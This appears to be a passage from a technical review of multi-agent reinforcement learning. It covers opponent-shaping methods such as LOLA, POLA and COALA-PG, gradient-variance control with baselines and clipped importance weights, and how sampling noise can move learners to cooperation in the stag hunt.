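The experiments with one step of memory used a game in which cooperating subtracts 1 from a player's own reward and adds $f/2$ to both players' rewards. The game is a social dilemma when $f$ is between 1 and 2. At $f = 4/3$ it is the game Foerster and colleagues used, except that the rewards are rescaled and shifted by a constant. All policies started close to random, and Zhao and colleagues ran each condition 20 times with the best settings they had found for it. They counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if its reward exceeded 80 per cent of the best joint outcome and both agents cooperated less than 65 per cent of the time after the other defected.

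With one parameter per situation, LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run for all values of $f$ above 1. With neural networks it failed at the lower values, and with the changed basis it failed completely. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat both with one parameter per situation and with neural networks, and kept most of its success with the changed basis. Naive learning never found it. The table gives average probabilities of cooperation at $f = 1.33$, with the agent's own last move listed first.

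| Method and policy | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, separate parameters | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
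| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Outer POLA, changed basis | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

POLA has a clear advantage with neural networks, but the policies it learned there are not strict tit-for-tat. They cooperated 45 per cent of the time after a single unanswered defection, which still counts as success under the 65 per cent threshold. Cooperation also became harder to learn as its benefit shrank. At $f = 1.1$, the degree of reciprocity needed to make cooperating worthwhile rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and outer POLA with the changed basis cooperated on the first move only 60 per cent of the time.

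Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent neural networks that could respond to the whole history of a 50-round game. Across ten random seeds, POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA agents often learned to defect. Agents that cooperate unconditionally would also cooperate with each other, so the researchers paired the trained agents with a program that always defects. The POLA agents mostly defected against it and scored close to 0, the best possible score against that program.

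The coin game gave a similar result. Two agents, red and blue, move on a three-by-three grid where coins appear one at a time. An agent earns 1 for taking any coin, and the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. If both take every coin they can, each earns 0 on average, while agents that take only their own colour can earn up to one third per step. POLA agents came close to that maximum and again defected against a fixed defector. LOLA agents quickly learned to take everything. This is compatible with the original LOLA results in this game, because Zhao and colleagues used a different network and estimator and corrected errors in the original environment, such as ties that always favoured red.

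In another version, agents inferred the other's policy from its actions instead of reading its parameters. This worked about as well in the full-history game and slightly less well in the coin game, probably because the inferred policies were noisy. An experiment with one step of memory showed the effect of the inner penalty. The agents' own policies kept separate parameters, and only the model of the other agent used a changed basis. After mutual cooperation, LOLA agents cooperated 23 per cent of the time and POLA agents practically always.

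These results required a lot of data. In the full-history game, each POLA update had 200 outer steps, each using three batches of 2,000 simulated games, or 1.2 million games in total. Agents that inferred the other agent's policy did so from another 400,000 real games played between updates.

### How much the trust region contributes

Anticipation appears to produce the cooperation, while the penalty on policy change makes anticipation work with more complicated policies. LOLA with separate parameters has no such penalty and finds tit-for-tat every time. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes the anticipation and leaves a naive learner, which never finds tit-for-tat.

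Zhao and colleagues did not report results for a learner with a policy penalty and no anticipation, so their results do not fully separate the effect of the penalty from that of anticipation. However, limiting the step alone would not turn a naive learner's gradient towards cooperation. They group MATRL, which combines independent trust-region steps through a small game, with LookAhead because it finds a best response without shaping the other agent's learning.

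In the full-history game, outer penalties of 30, 100 and 200 gave similar results, so the size of the agent's own trust region mattered little within that range. The results depended more on the inner penalty and the inner step size, which determine how much the agent expects its partner's policy to change.

Single-agent trust regions make it safe to reuse data, but this practical benefit did not carry over either. When Zhao and colleagues reused the same samples for several outer steps, agents learned to reciprocate much less consistently. Each agent has to estimate from the batch how its policy would affect the other agent's learning, and this information seems to go out of date quickly.

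### Anticipation when interests are opposed

In *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020), Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues developed a counterpart for two-player zero-sum games. Their approximation of the game includes a term for the interaction between the two players' updates. Both players then move to the Nash equilibrium of this approximate game, with a penalty or trust region limiting the size of the move. In a series expansion of the solution, the first term corresponds to naive learning and the first two terms together correspond to LOLA.

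In matching pennies, each update by naive learners multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+16\eta^2}$. Under the formula that Prajapat and colleagues derive for the penalised version, each update divides the distance by the same factor, so the players approach the equilibrium instead of moving away from it.

They also compared two trust-region methods in a simulated soccer game. The version with the interaction term beat the version without it in 85 per cent of matches. Because both versions had a trust region, this is a cleaner test of anticipation than the POLA experiments, but the game is purely competitive, so it cannot test cooperation. The method also computes both players' updates together from both sets of gradients, so it does not meet the no-communication condition.

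### Learning-aware policy gradients

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides shaping methods into those that build the other agent's update into their own learning rule, as LOLA does, and those that learn to shape by observing how their behaviour changes the other agent. COALA-PG, the learning-aware method of Meulemans and colleagues, is in the second group. It extends the agent's memory and objective over many consecutive episodes. The other agent learns between episodes, so its learning becomes part of the environment, and an ordinary policy gradient can reinforce moves that lead the other agent to learn something useful.

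The difficulty is giving each move the right amount of credit. A naive learner updates from a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. With 100 games, a single move has about one hundredth of the influence on the update that it would have with one game, but the updated policy then affects all 100 games. COALA-PG therefore credits a move with the remaining reward from its own game in the current episode and the rewards from all the games in later episodes. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, gives too much weight to the current episode. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS rule in a mixed group, all the agents ended up defecting.

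An agent that shapes a naive learner learns to extort it, making cooperation the learner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, they shaped each other into cooperating. Agents that trained with a mix of naive and learning-aware partners learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents, without being told which kind of partner they faced. In a group that contained only learning-aware agents, all of them defected, because no agent could observe a partner learning between episodes. These results came from exact gradients with 32 random seeds, and agents that learned from samples showed the same pattern over five seeds. In CleanUp-lite, a two-player game about cleaning a shared river, agents from mixed groups divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods.

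This account also explains a limit of LOLA. A LOLA agent may predict more than one naive step by its partner. With few steps, the predicted policy stays close to that of the real partner, which is also a LOLA agent, and the two learn to cooperate. With many steps, the predicted partner behaves more like an ordinary naive learner, and each agent learns to extort such a learner even though its real partner is a LOLA agent. A policy trained with 20 predicted steps extorted a newly created naive learner, and two such agents earned little when they played each other. POLA's inner penalty keeps the predicted partner close to the real one, so it may guard against the same failure. In the experiment with inferred policies, POLA took 100 to 200 penalised inner steps and still learned to cooperate, but no experiment has compared LOLA and POLA under matched conditions.

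### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did not divide agents into naive and learning-aware types. They trained two learners on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against each other and half against fixed strategies with one step of memory and random probabilities of cooperating. A learner was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves and adapt within the game. This adaptation made it vulnerable to extortion. As the learners' weights changed over many games, their attempts to extort each other turned into cooperation.

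Both of the learning algorithms they tried led to cooperation, over ten random seeds. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. A2C agents are naive learners, and they cooperated because of the partners they met and the length of their memory. The other algorithm forms each new policy as

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{\beta \hat Q(a)},$$

where $p$ is the learned model's prediction of the agent's own action and $\hat Q$ its estimate of the action's value. This is also the policy that maximises expected value minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$, so the algorithm contains a soft trust region. Since A2C has no such penalty and also reached cooperation, the penalty was not necessary for it. Training only against another learner led to defection, as did telling the agents which partner they faced.

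Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to act as the learning rule. At deployment their method, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has observed. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, copies of DUOS that started from random policies cooperated in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end of 50 short matches. DUOS exploited a naive learner, cooperating in only 16.4 per cent of rounds by the end while its partner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

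Their tournament also tests the older methods under harsher conditions. An adapted version of POLA, which inferred its partner's policy from 20 rounds at a time, scored 0.06 in play against itself, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for DUOS. The same code reproduced the original one-step-memory results, so the shortage of data is a likely reason for the low score. Against a naive learner, this version earned 3.75 per round while its partner earned 1.26, which shows that an agent can shape another's learning to exploit it as well as to cooperate.

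Lee and colleagues reimplemented COALA-PG, which has no released code, and confirmed that it extorts naive learners, but they could not reproduce cooperation in mixed groups. Advantage Alignment, which shapes the other agent's learning using estimates of that agent's advantages, failed in all six of their attempts on the prisoner's dilemma.

Advantage Alignment is also the basis of the most direct combination of shaping with PPO. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage for agent $i$ as

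$$A_i^*(t) = A_i(t) + \beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t),$$

where $A_i(t)$ is the agent's advantage at time $t$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If earlier moves have turned out well for agent $i$, it gets extra credit for actions that benefit agent $j$, and if they have turned out badly, for actions that harm agent $j$. This amounts to a graded form of reciprocity. PPO then clips the update as usual, so clipping limits the step while the modified advantage supplies the reason to cooperate.

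### What each method needs to know

The methods differ greatly in how well they fit agents that exchange nothing.

| Method | Information about the other agent | Meets the no-communication condition? |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and POLA, standard versions | Its exact policy parameters and its rewards | No |
| LOLA and POLA with inferred policies | Its observed actions and its rewards | Only if its rewards are known or observable |
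| Trust-region competitive optimisation | Its gradients, in a joint calculation | No |
| Proximal Advantage Alignment | Estimates of its advantages, which depend on its rewards | Only if its rewards are known or observable |
| COALA-PG | Observed history | Yes, given naive learners to train with |
| A2C with mixed partners | Observed history | Yes, given fixed strategies to train with |
| DUOS | Observed history | Yes, after training in which the designers control the partners |

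POLA-DiCE also needs a simulator of the game, even when it infers the other agent's policy. An agent could build the simulator without communicating with its partner, but only if it knew the rules of the game and its partner's reward function.

Methods that use only observed history still depend on which partners an agent trained with. A developer can generate random fixed strategies without consulting anyone, so two parties could train their agents against such strategies separately. Cooperation is less certain if only one of them also trains its agent against other learners. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies and let a new agent learn against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

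## Why gradient variance grows with the number of agents, and how it is controlled

An agent's gradient is harder to estimate accurately when there are several agents, because each agent's reward also depends on what the others happened to do in the sampled games. A trust region does not make this estimate more accurate.

### How other agents' choices enter the estimate

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ an unbiased estimate of it from one sample. The gradient variance is the expected squared distance between them, $\mathbb E\|\hat g - g\|^2$. Averaging the estimates from $n$ independent samples divides this variance by $n$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\|g\|$ divided by the square root of the variance.

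In the single-round prisoner's dilemma where both agents cooperate half the time, each agent's true gradient is −0.375. An agent estimates it from one round by multiplying its payoff by +0.5 if it cooperated and by −0.5 if it defected. It may first subtract from the payoff a baseline, a number that does not depend on its own move. The agent makes each move half the time, so the baseline's contributions cancel on average, and the baseline changes the estimate's variance but not its mean. The same holds for any policy, because action probabilities always add up to 1.

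The table shows the estimate after each of the four equally likely outcomes, with the agent's own move first.

| Method | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with no baseline | +1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2.05 |
| Payoff minus the average payoff, 2.25 | +0.375 | −1.125 | −1.375 | +0.625 | 0.78 |
| Payoff minus the average payoff given the partner's move | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.016 |
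| Exact average payoff of the agent's own move, minus 2.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |

With the average payoff as the baseline, the standard deviation is 0.88, more than twice the size of the gradient, and half of the outcomes point towards cooperation. All of this variance comes from the partner's random moves. An agent that knew the exact average payoff of each of its moves would get a gradient of −0.375 every time.

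### A reward that depends on everyone

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used a simple game to show how quickly this problem grows. Each of $N$ agents chooses action 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all receive a reward of 1 if everyone chooses action 1 and 0 otherwise. If each agent's parameter is simply its probability of choosing action 1, one sample gives a gradient estimate of 2 after a success and 0 after a failure. Successes have probability $2^{-N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

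$$\frac{2\cdot 2^{-N}}{\sqrt{4\cdot 2^{-N}(1-2^{-N})}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2^N-1}}.$$

| Agents | Chance of success | True gradient | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.0039 | 0.03 |

The variance is lower with ten agents than with two, but only because nearly every sample gives an estimate of zero. As agents are added, the true gradient shrinks much faster than the standard deviation. An agent must average 3 samples with one partner, and 1,023 with nine, to reduce the standard deviation of its estimate to the size of the true gradient.

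Lowe and colleagues conclude that the chance of a step in the right direction is $2^{-N}$. In this game the other samples produce no step, so the agents learn slowly but do not move the wrong way. The published derivation omits a factor of 2 from the estimate, which does not affect the ratio. The proposition as worded also differs from the proof, because it rewards the agents for agreeing on either action. Under that reward, the gradient contributions towards 0 and 1 cancel when every agent chooses at random, so the true gradient is zero and no direction is correct.

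Subtracting the average reward does little to reduce gradient variance when there are many agents. It lowers the variance by a third with two agents but by only 0.1 per cent with ten.

### How much noise each additional agent adds

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a limit on the noise that other agents add. They compare two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient. One uses a central critic, which values the combination of actions that all the agents took. The other uses a local critic, which values only agent $i$'s action, averaged over what the others might do. The central estimate has the higher variance, and the difference is at most

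$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2.$$

$B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla\log\pi_i$, and $\epsilon_j$ is the largest absolute advantage that agent $j$'s action can have, given the other agents' actions. The limit grows in proportion to the number of other agents and to the square of how much their actions matter, so two other agents whose actions matter little may add less noise than a single influential one.

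This seems to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who recommend central critics to reduce variance, but the two papers make different assumptions. Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics are exact, and an exact local critic has already averaged over the other agents' behaviour. A real agent has to learn that average from noisy rewards while the other agents keep changing, so a local critic moves the noise from the gradient into the learning of the critic. In the game with ten agents, an exact local critic with the right baseline would remove all the variance, but to learn the critic's values, the agent would have to wait about a thousand rounds for each success.

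Lowe and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own central critic, trained on all agents' observations and actions. In a cooperative communication task where an agent had to reach a target landmark, their method, MADDPG, succeeded in 84.0 per cent of episodes. DDPG, the same kind of learner with local critics, succeeded in 32.0 per cent, and TRPO, which used a trust region but no central critic, in 20.6 per cent. A central critic also removes much of the non-stationarity, so lower variance may explain only part of MADDPG's gain over DDPG.

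### The optimal baseline

The variance of a central estimate comes from the situation, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action. A baseline can reduce only the variance from the agent's own action. COMA, an earlier method for teams, uses a counterfactual baseline, which is the average value of the agent's possible actions with the others' actions held fixed. This baseline, shown in the third row of the prisoner's dilemma table, reduces the variance from 0.78 to 0.016. The remaining variance arises because the true gradient depends on whether the partner cooperated.

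Kuba and colleagues prove that with this baseline the excess variance over a local estimate is at most $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which no longer depends on the number of agents. They also derive the baseline that minimises the variance:

$$b^*(s,a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb E_{a_i\sim\pi_i}\left[Q(s,a_{-i},a_i)\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\|^2\right]}{\mathbb E_{a_i\sim\pi_i}\left[\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\|^2\right]}.$$

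Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The formula is a weighted average of action values, with more weight on actions that would move the parameters further. Rare actions usually move them further, so an error in their value adds more noise.

A small example from the paper has three actions.

| Action | Probability | Value | Squared gradient | Weight in the optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
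| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.46 | 0.43 |

The counterfactual baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The variance is about 1,320 with no baseline, 1,020 with the counterfactual baseline and 673 with the optimal baseline. Kuba and colleagues give 1,015 for the counterfactual baseline, apparently because of rounding. When an agent has only two actions, the optimal baseline removes all the variance that comes from the agent's own choice of action.

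Calculating the gradient for every weight of a neural network would take a lot of computation, so the practical version uses the gradient with respect to the network's outputs. There are about as many outputs as actions.

Kuba and colleagues added the optimal baseline to COMA and multi-agent PPO and ran each test with five random seeds. They report that it reduced the variance of the gradient's size by 40 per cent in a team of 27. In four simulated robotics tasks, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by only 3 to 9 per cent. On one StarCraft map, the baseline raised the win rate of multi-agent PPO from zero to 90 per cent. The version of PPO used for comparison lacked its usual advantage estimator, which also reduces variance, because the optimal baseline requires a different kind of critic. The increase in win rate may therefore overstate the gain over a well-tuned PPO.

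### What an agent can compute alone

The choice of baseline determines how much an agent has to know about the others.

| Baseline | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Average reward, overall or in each situation | Its own observations and rewards |
| Optimal baseline with a local critic | Its own policy, observations, actions and rewards |
| Counterfactual baseline | The other agents' actions, and a critic that values combinations of actions |
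| Optimal baseline with a central critic | The same, and its own policy's gradients |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can learn from past rounds how its payoff depends on both moves, so it can use a counterfactual baseline without exchanging messages. In StarCraft, units see only part of the battlefield, so a central critic needs information that an independent learner does not have.

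Lowe and colleagues warn that baselines work poorly when the other agents keep changing. If an agent uses full sampled returns, an outdated baseline still adds no bias, but it removes less variance. An outdated critic can bias the gradient if its estimates replace the sampled returns.

### Why correcting for other agents' updates multiplies ratios

HAPPO, the PPO method that updates a team's agents one after another, has a further source of noise. By the time the tenth agent updates, nine others have new policies, but the data still come from their old ones. The tenth agent corrects for this by giving more weight to samples in which the others took actions that have since become more likely. Independent agents choose separately, so the probability of their combined actions is a product, and the weight for agent $m$ is the product of the earlier agents' probability ratios:

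$$R_m = \prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{\tilde\pi_k(a_k\mid s)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid s)}.$$

The weights average 1 over the old data, and with them the estimate of the advantage is unbiased. But their variance in a given situation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_m) = \prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(1+\operatorname{Var}(r_k)\right) - 1,$$

where $r_k$ is the ratio for agent $k$. If an agent changes its probability of an action from 0.5 to $0.5+d$, its ratio has a variance of $4d^2$. The next table applies this to teams in which every earlier agent makes the same change.

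| Change by each earlier agent | Variance with 1 earlier agent | Variance with 16 earlier agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 34.5 |

Small updates keep the product under control for much longer, so a trust region limits this kind of noise as well as the policy change.

In *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021) explain the growth with a different inequality: the variance of the product is at least the product of the variances. This is true, but it does not imply the exponential growth they infer from it, because if each variance is 0.04, for example, the product of the variances shrinks as more agents join. The exact formula above does give exponential growth once there are enough agents.

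### How large the noise becomes

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) constructs a game in which the weights grow especially fast. An even number of agents choose between two actions at random. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if at least half choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. The agents then update their policies one at a time, all using the same sampled round, with a KL penalty on each update.

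Suppose the sampled round went well. The first agent raises the probability of the action it took from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. The second agent multiplies the advantage by 1.5, so it raises its own probability of the same action more, to about 0.81. Each agent passes a larger weight to the next. A fixed penalty does not stop this, because a large enough weighted advantage outweighs it. A fixed update radius would at least cap each agent's step.

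Le and Ta prove that for the $m$th agent, the average weight under the new policies is at least

$$\frac{1.5^{\,m-1}}{2},$$

which is about 328 for the seventeenth agent. This average equals the mean squared weight under the old policies, which appears in their upper limit on the variance. A large upper limit does not in general prove a large variance. In this game, though, the advantage is always close to 1 or −1, so the variance grows at nearly the same rate.

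They also measured the variance while training HAPPO on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. They scaled the advantages so that the first agent's had a standard deviation of 1. The highest variances during training were about 10 with six agents controlling a walker, about 100 with eight agents controlling a four-legged robot, and a million with 17 agents controlling a humanoid. The growth depended on the task as well as the number of agents. HAPPO randomly changes the order in which agents update, which spreads the noisiest positions among them.

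### Removing the large weights

The solution that Le and Ta propose is to replace every weight above 1 with 1. Agent $m$ then maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\hat\pi_m(a_m\mid s)}{\pi_m(a_m\mid s)}-1\right)\min(R_m,1)\,A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

minus a KL penalty, where $\hat\pi_m$ is its candidate policy and $a$ the combined action. The variance of the weighted advantage can no longer exceed $A_{\max}^2$, however many agents there are.

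This introduces bias because the agent still discounts actions that its teammates have become less likely to take, but gives no extra weight to those they have become more likely to take. In the earlier game, the reward is 2 if exactly one of two agents chooses action 1, −1 if both do and 0 if neither does. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of choosing action 1, and the first lowers its probability to 0.4. The second agent's two actions then have the same expected reward, 0.8.

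| Weight on old data | Estimated gain from action 1 over action 0 |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.5 |
| Correction with weights above 1 removed | −0.2 |
| Full correction | 0 |

The clipped weights remove part of the error from the outdated data. The second agent would still move towards action 0, although it gains nothing by doing so.

In the lower limit on a team's improvement, this bias adds a penalty of

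$$\frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\alpha_m\sum_{i<m}\alpha_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures agent $i$'s policy change. Halving every policy change quarters the penalty, so a trust region also limits the bias that clipping introduces.

Le and Ta then state a convergence theorem. After $K$ rounds of updates, a policy picked at random from those rounds is a Nash equilibrium up to a possible gain of

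$$O\left(\frac{A_{\max}\sqrt{N\log|\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\right)$$

for any agent that deviates, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions per agent and $A_{\max}$ now covers all policies. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes exact advantages, so it covers the bias from clipping but not the benefit of lower variance.

The proof also appears to show something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It compares all the agent's policies during training with one fixed alternative and limits the average gain from switching to it. An equilibrium requires that no alternative be better at the chosen round, and the best alternative can change from round to round. The same argument would apply to matching pennies, where players can circle the equilibrium even though no fixed policy would have earned them much more. A common reward may rule out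 such circling, but the published proof does not use it to do so.

The experiments are more encouraging. Adding the new objective to HAPPO kept the variance around 1 in the robotics tasks. This version performed best on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. On the third, which has 27 agents, it avoided HAPPO's instability but finished slightly behind multi-agent PPO. In simple tasks with at most three agents, the methods differed negligibly, as expected if the noise builds up with the number of agents. The new version beat HAPPO in five of six robotics tasks with half the usual number of parallel simulations, and in four with a quarter. Le and Ta ran each condition with at least three random seeds, which is few for comparing noisy methods.

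### Double clipping

Coordinated PPO (CoPPO) also limits the product of ratios, but its agents update at the same time, and each agent's objective includes the ratios of all the others. Without a limit on the product, the other agents may use up the clipping range and leave one agent almost unable to update. A large product can also cause a very large gradient when the advantage is negative, because PPO's pessimistic minimum then leaves large ratios unclipped.

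Wu and colleagues therefore clip twice. They first limit the product of the other agents' ratios to between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, then multiply it by the agent's own ratio and apply PPO's usual clipping with a wider range $\epsilon_1$. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.2$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$, an agent can always raise the probability of a good action by at least 9 per cent before clipping removes the gradient, since $1.2/1.1$ is about 1.09.

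The two methods treat extreme products differently.

| Ratios of 16 other agents | Full product | Weight in Le and Ta's method | Weight in CoPPO with $\epsilon_2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 | 18.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| All 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.9 |

Le and Ta's method almost ignores a sample whose combined action has become rare. CoPPO keeps that sample at nearly full weight, although it is weak evidence of how the other agents will now behave.

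Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO in a game with four agents and nine actions. The team earned 50 if all four chose the same action, lost 50 if exactly three did, and otherwise lost 40. Over 100 runs, CoPPO had the highest average reward and the lowest gradient variance of the four methods. When they varied the inner range, an intermediate value gave the best reward, because narrowing the range lowers the variance but also discards information about what the other agents are learning. They found the same pattern on two StarCraft maps. In the later comparison by Le and Ta, CoPPO with its recommended settings failed to converge on one very hard map.

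### Step size and direction depend on each other

Suppose an estimate makes an angle $\varphi$ with the true gradient $g$. A small step of length $\delta$ along the estimate changes the return by roughly

$$\delta\,\|g\|\cos\varphi - c\,\delta^2,$$

where $c$ allows for the error of the straight-line approximation. A trust region limits the second term, while variance control raises the first. If noise reduces $\cos\varphi$ from 1 to one third, the largest step that still improves the return also falls to a third of its length. If the estimate points the wrong way, $\cos\varphi$ is negative and no step length helps. The trust region then only limits the damage.

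TRPO scales each step to fill the trust region, so a gradient estimate that is mostly noise produces as large a policy change as an accurate one. Averaging over more samples or using a better baseline improves the direction of the step, which lets the agent benefit from a larger radius.

The experiments by Le and Ta give mixed evidence on whether a strict trust region makes up for noisy advantage estimates. On the StarCraft map with 27 agents, HATRPO, which enforces a KL limit, learned more slowly than HAPPO but remained stable, while HAPPO did not. Removing the large weights improved HATRPO in every robotics task, and Le and Ta describe it as more sensitive to extreme updates than HAPPO in those tasks. A KL limit seems to prevent the worst failures but not to remove the need for better advantage estimates.

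### When each agent has its own reward

Most of these variance results do not depend on a common reward. A baseline adds no bias whichever return the agent maximises, and the formula for the optimal baseline needs only that agent's own values. The bound on excess variance also still holds if $\epsilon_j$ measures how much agent $j$'s action affects agent $i$'s return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bound is 1 and the actual excess is 0.78. The variance of the ratio product depends on how far the other agents' policies moved, whatever the reason.

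The guarantees for the team do not carry over to agents with separate rewards, because they concern a single shared return. These agents also need not reinforce the same combined action, so the chain of growing steps in Le and Ta's game is less likely. The argument behind Le and Ta's convergence theorem would still limit each agent's average gain from switching to a fixed policy, but this limit does not lead to cooperation.

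Only one of these four papers, by Lowe and colleagues, tested agents with opposed interests. In one task, two agents tried to reach a target while keeping an adversary away from it. When the two agents were trained with local critics, giving the adversary a central critic instead of a local one raised the share of episodes in which it reached the target from 38.6 to 59.0 per cent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, better gradient estimates make agents learn to defect more reliably. Suppose an agent changes its probability of cooperating by 0.01 after every round, in the direction of its gradient estimate. When both agents cooperate half the time and use the average payoff as a baseline, two of the four possible outcomes make an agent more cooperative and two make it less cooperative. With the counterfactual baseline, all four make it less cooperative.

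## When randomness in learning helps cooperation

Noisy gradient estimates delay defection in the single-round prisoner's dilemma but don't prevent it. In the stag hunt, cooperation and defection are both stable, so two agents that start by defecting and follow their exact gradients will keep defecting. In games like this, a few misleading samples can move the agents to lasting cooperation, which is better for both.

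### Four kinds of variation

Research on cooperation uses the words "noise" and "variance" for four different things.

| Kind | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | An agent's update, depending on which games its batch happens to contain | Larger batches, better baselines |
| Exploration | An agent's moves, because it deliberately tries actions that look worse | A lower exploration rate |
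| Population variance | The policies of different agents at the same time | Identical starting policies and identical updates |
| Learning-rate differences | How far different agents move in response to the same gradient | One shared learning rate |

Gradient variance is a form of sampling error. Exploration, population variance and learning-rate differences can all exist even if every agent computes its gradient exactly. The four also interact. For example, sampling error makes agents that started with the same policy diverge, which creates population variance.

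### How sampling error can end mutual defection

The clearest result on sampling error concerns Q-learning, which does not follow a policy gradient. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. After each batch of games, it moves its estimates a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the values it observed. When two estimates are close, a single update can switch the agent from almost always defecting to almost always cooperating.

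In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners in a single-round stag hunt. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier stag hunt, except that catching a stag together was worth 4 instead of 3. Both players started by hunting hare.

At that point, a player hunts stag only when it explores. Its partner is nearly always hunting hare, so the attempt usually earns 0, and the player keeps valuing stag below hare, which earns 1. Occasionally both players explore stag in the same game and earn 4. In a large batch, the many failed attempts outweigh this success. In a small batch, the success can make up much of the evidence, and a few such batches can raise the estimate for stag above the estimate for hare. Once both players prefer stag, they regularly earn 4 and have no reason to return to hare.

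The typical size of the random error in an update is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the error. The chance of escaping from defection falls much faster. Geng and colleagues derived approximate rates, per update, at which the players leave each outcome:

$$\text{rate of leaving cooperation} \approx e^{-Bu^2/\alpha}, \quad u = \frac{R-T}{T-P},$$

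$$\text{rate of leaving defection} \approx e^{-Bv^2/\alpha}, \quad v = \frac{P-S}{R-S}.$$

In each fraction, the payoff difference in the numerator is the gap between the two value estimates that the errors must overcome. The difference in the denominator is how much the payoff changes when both players explore at the same time. For leaving defection in this game, the gap is 1 and the change is 4, so the exponent is $-B/(16\alpha)$. For leaving cooperation, the gap is 2 and the change is 1, so the exponent is $-4B/\alpha$. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten extra games per batch make an escape from defection about 500 times rarer. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on these exponents as doubling the batch size.

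In the long run, the players spend more time in whichever outcome is harder to leave. According to Geng and colleagues, that outcome is cooperation when $R+S > T+P$, which means that hunting stag is the better choice against a partner who hunts stag half the time. Here $R+S$ is 4 and $T+P$ is 3, so the players spend more time cooperating in the long run.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. According to the formulas for the two rates, players leave defection more readily than cooperation whenever

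$$(P-S)(T-P) < (R-T)(R-S).$$

In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both $R+S$ and $T+P$ equal 3. But the products are 1 and 3, so cooperation is still favoured in the long run. This holds until $T$, the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, rises from 2 to 2.5.

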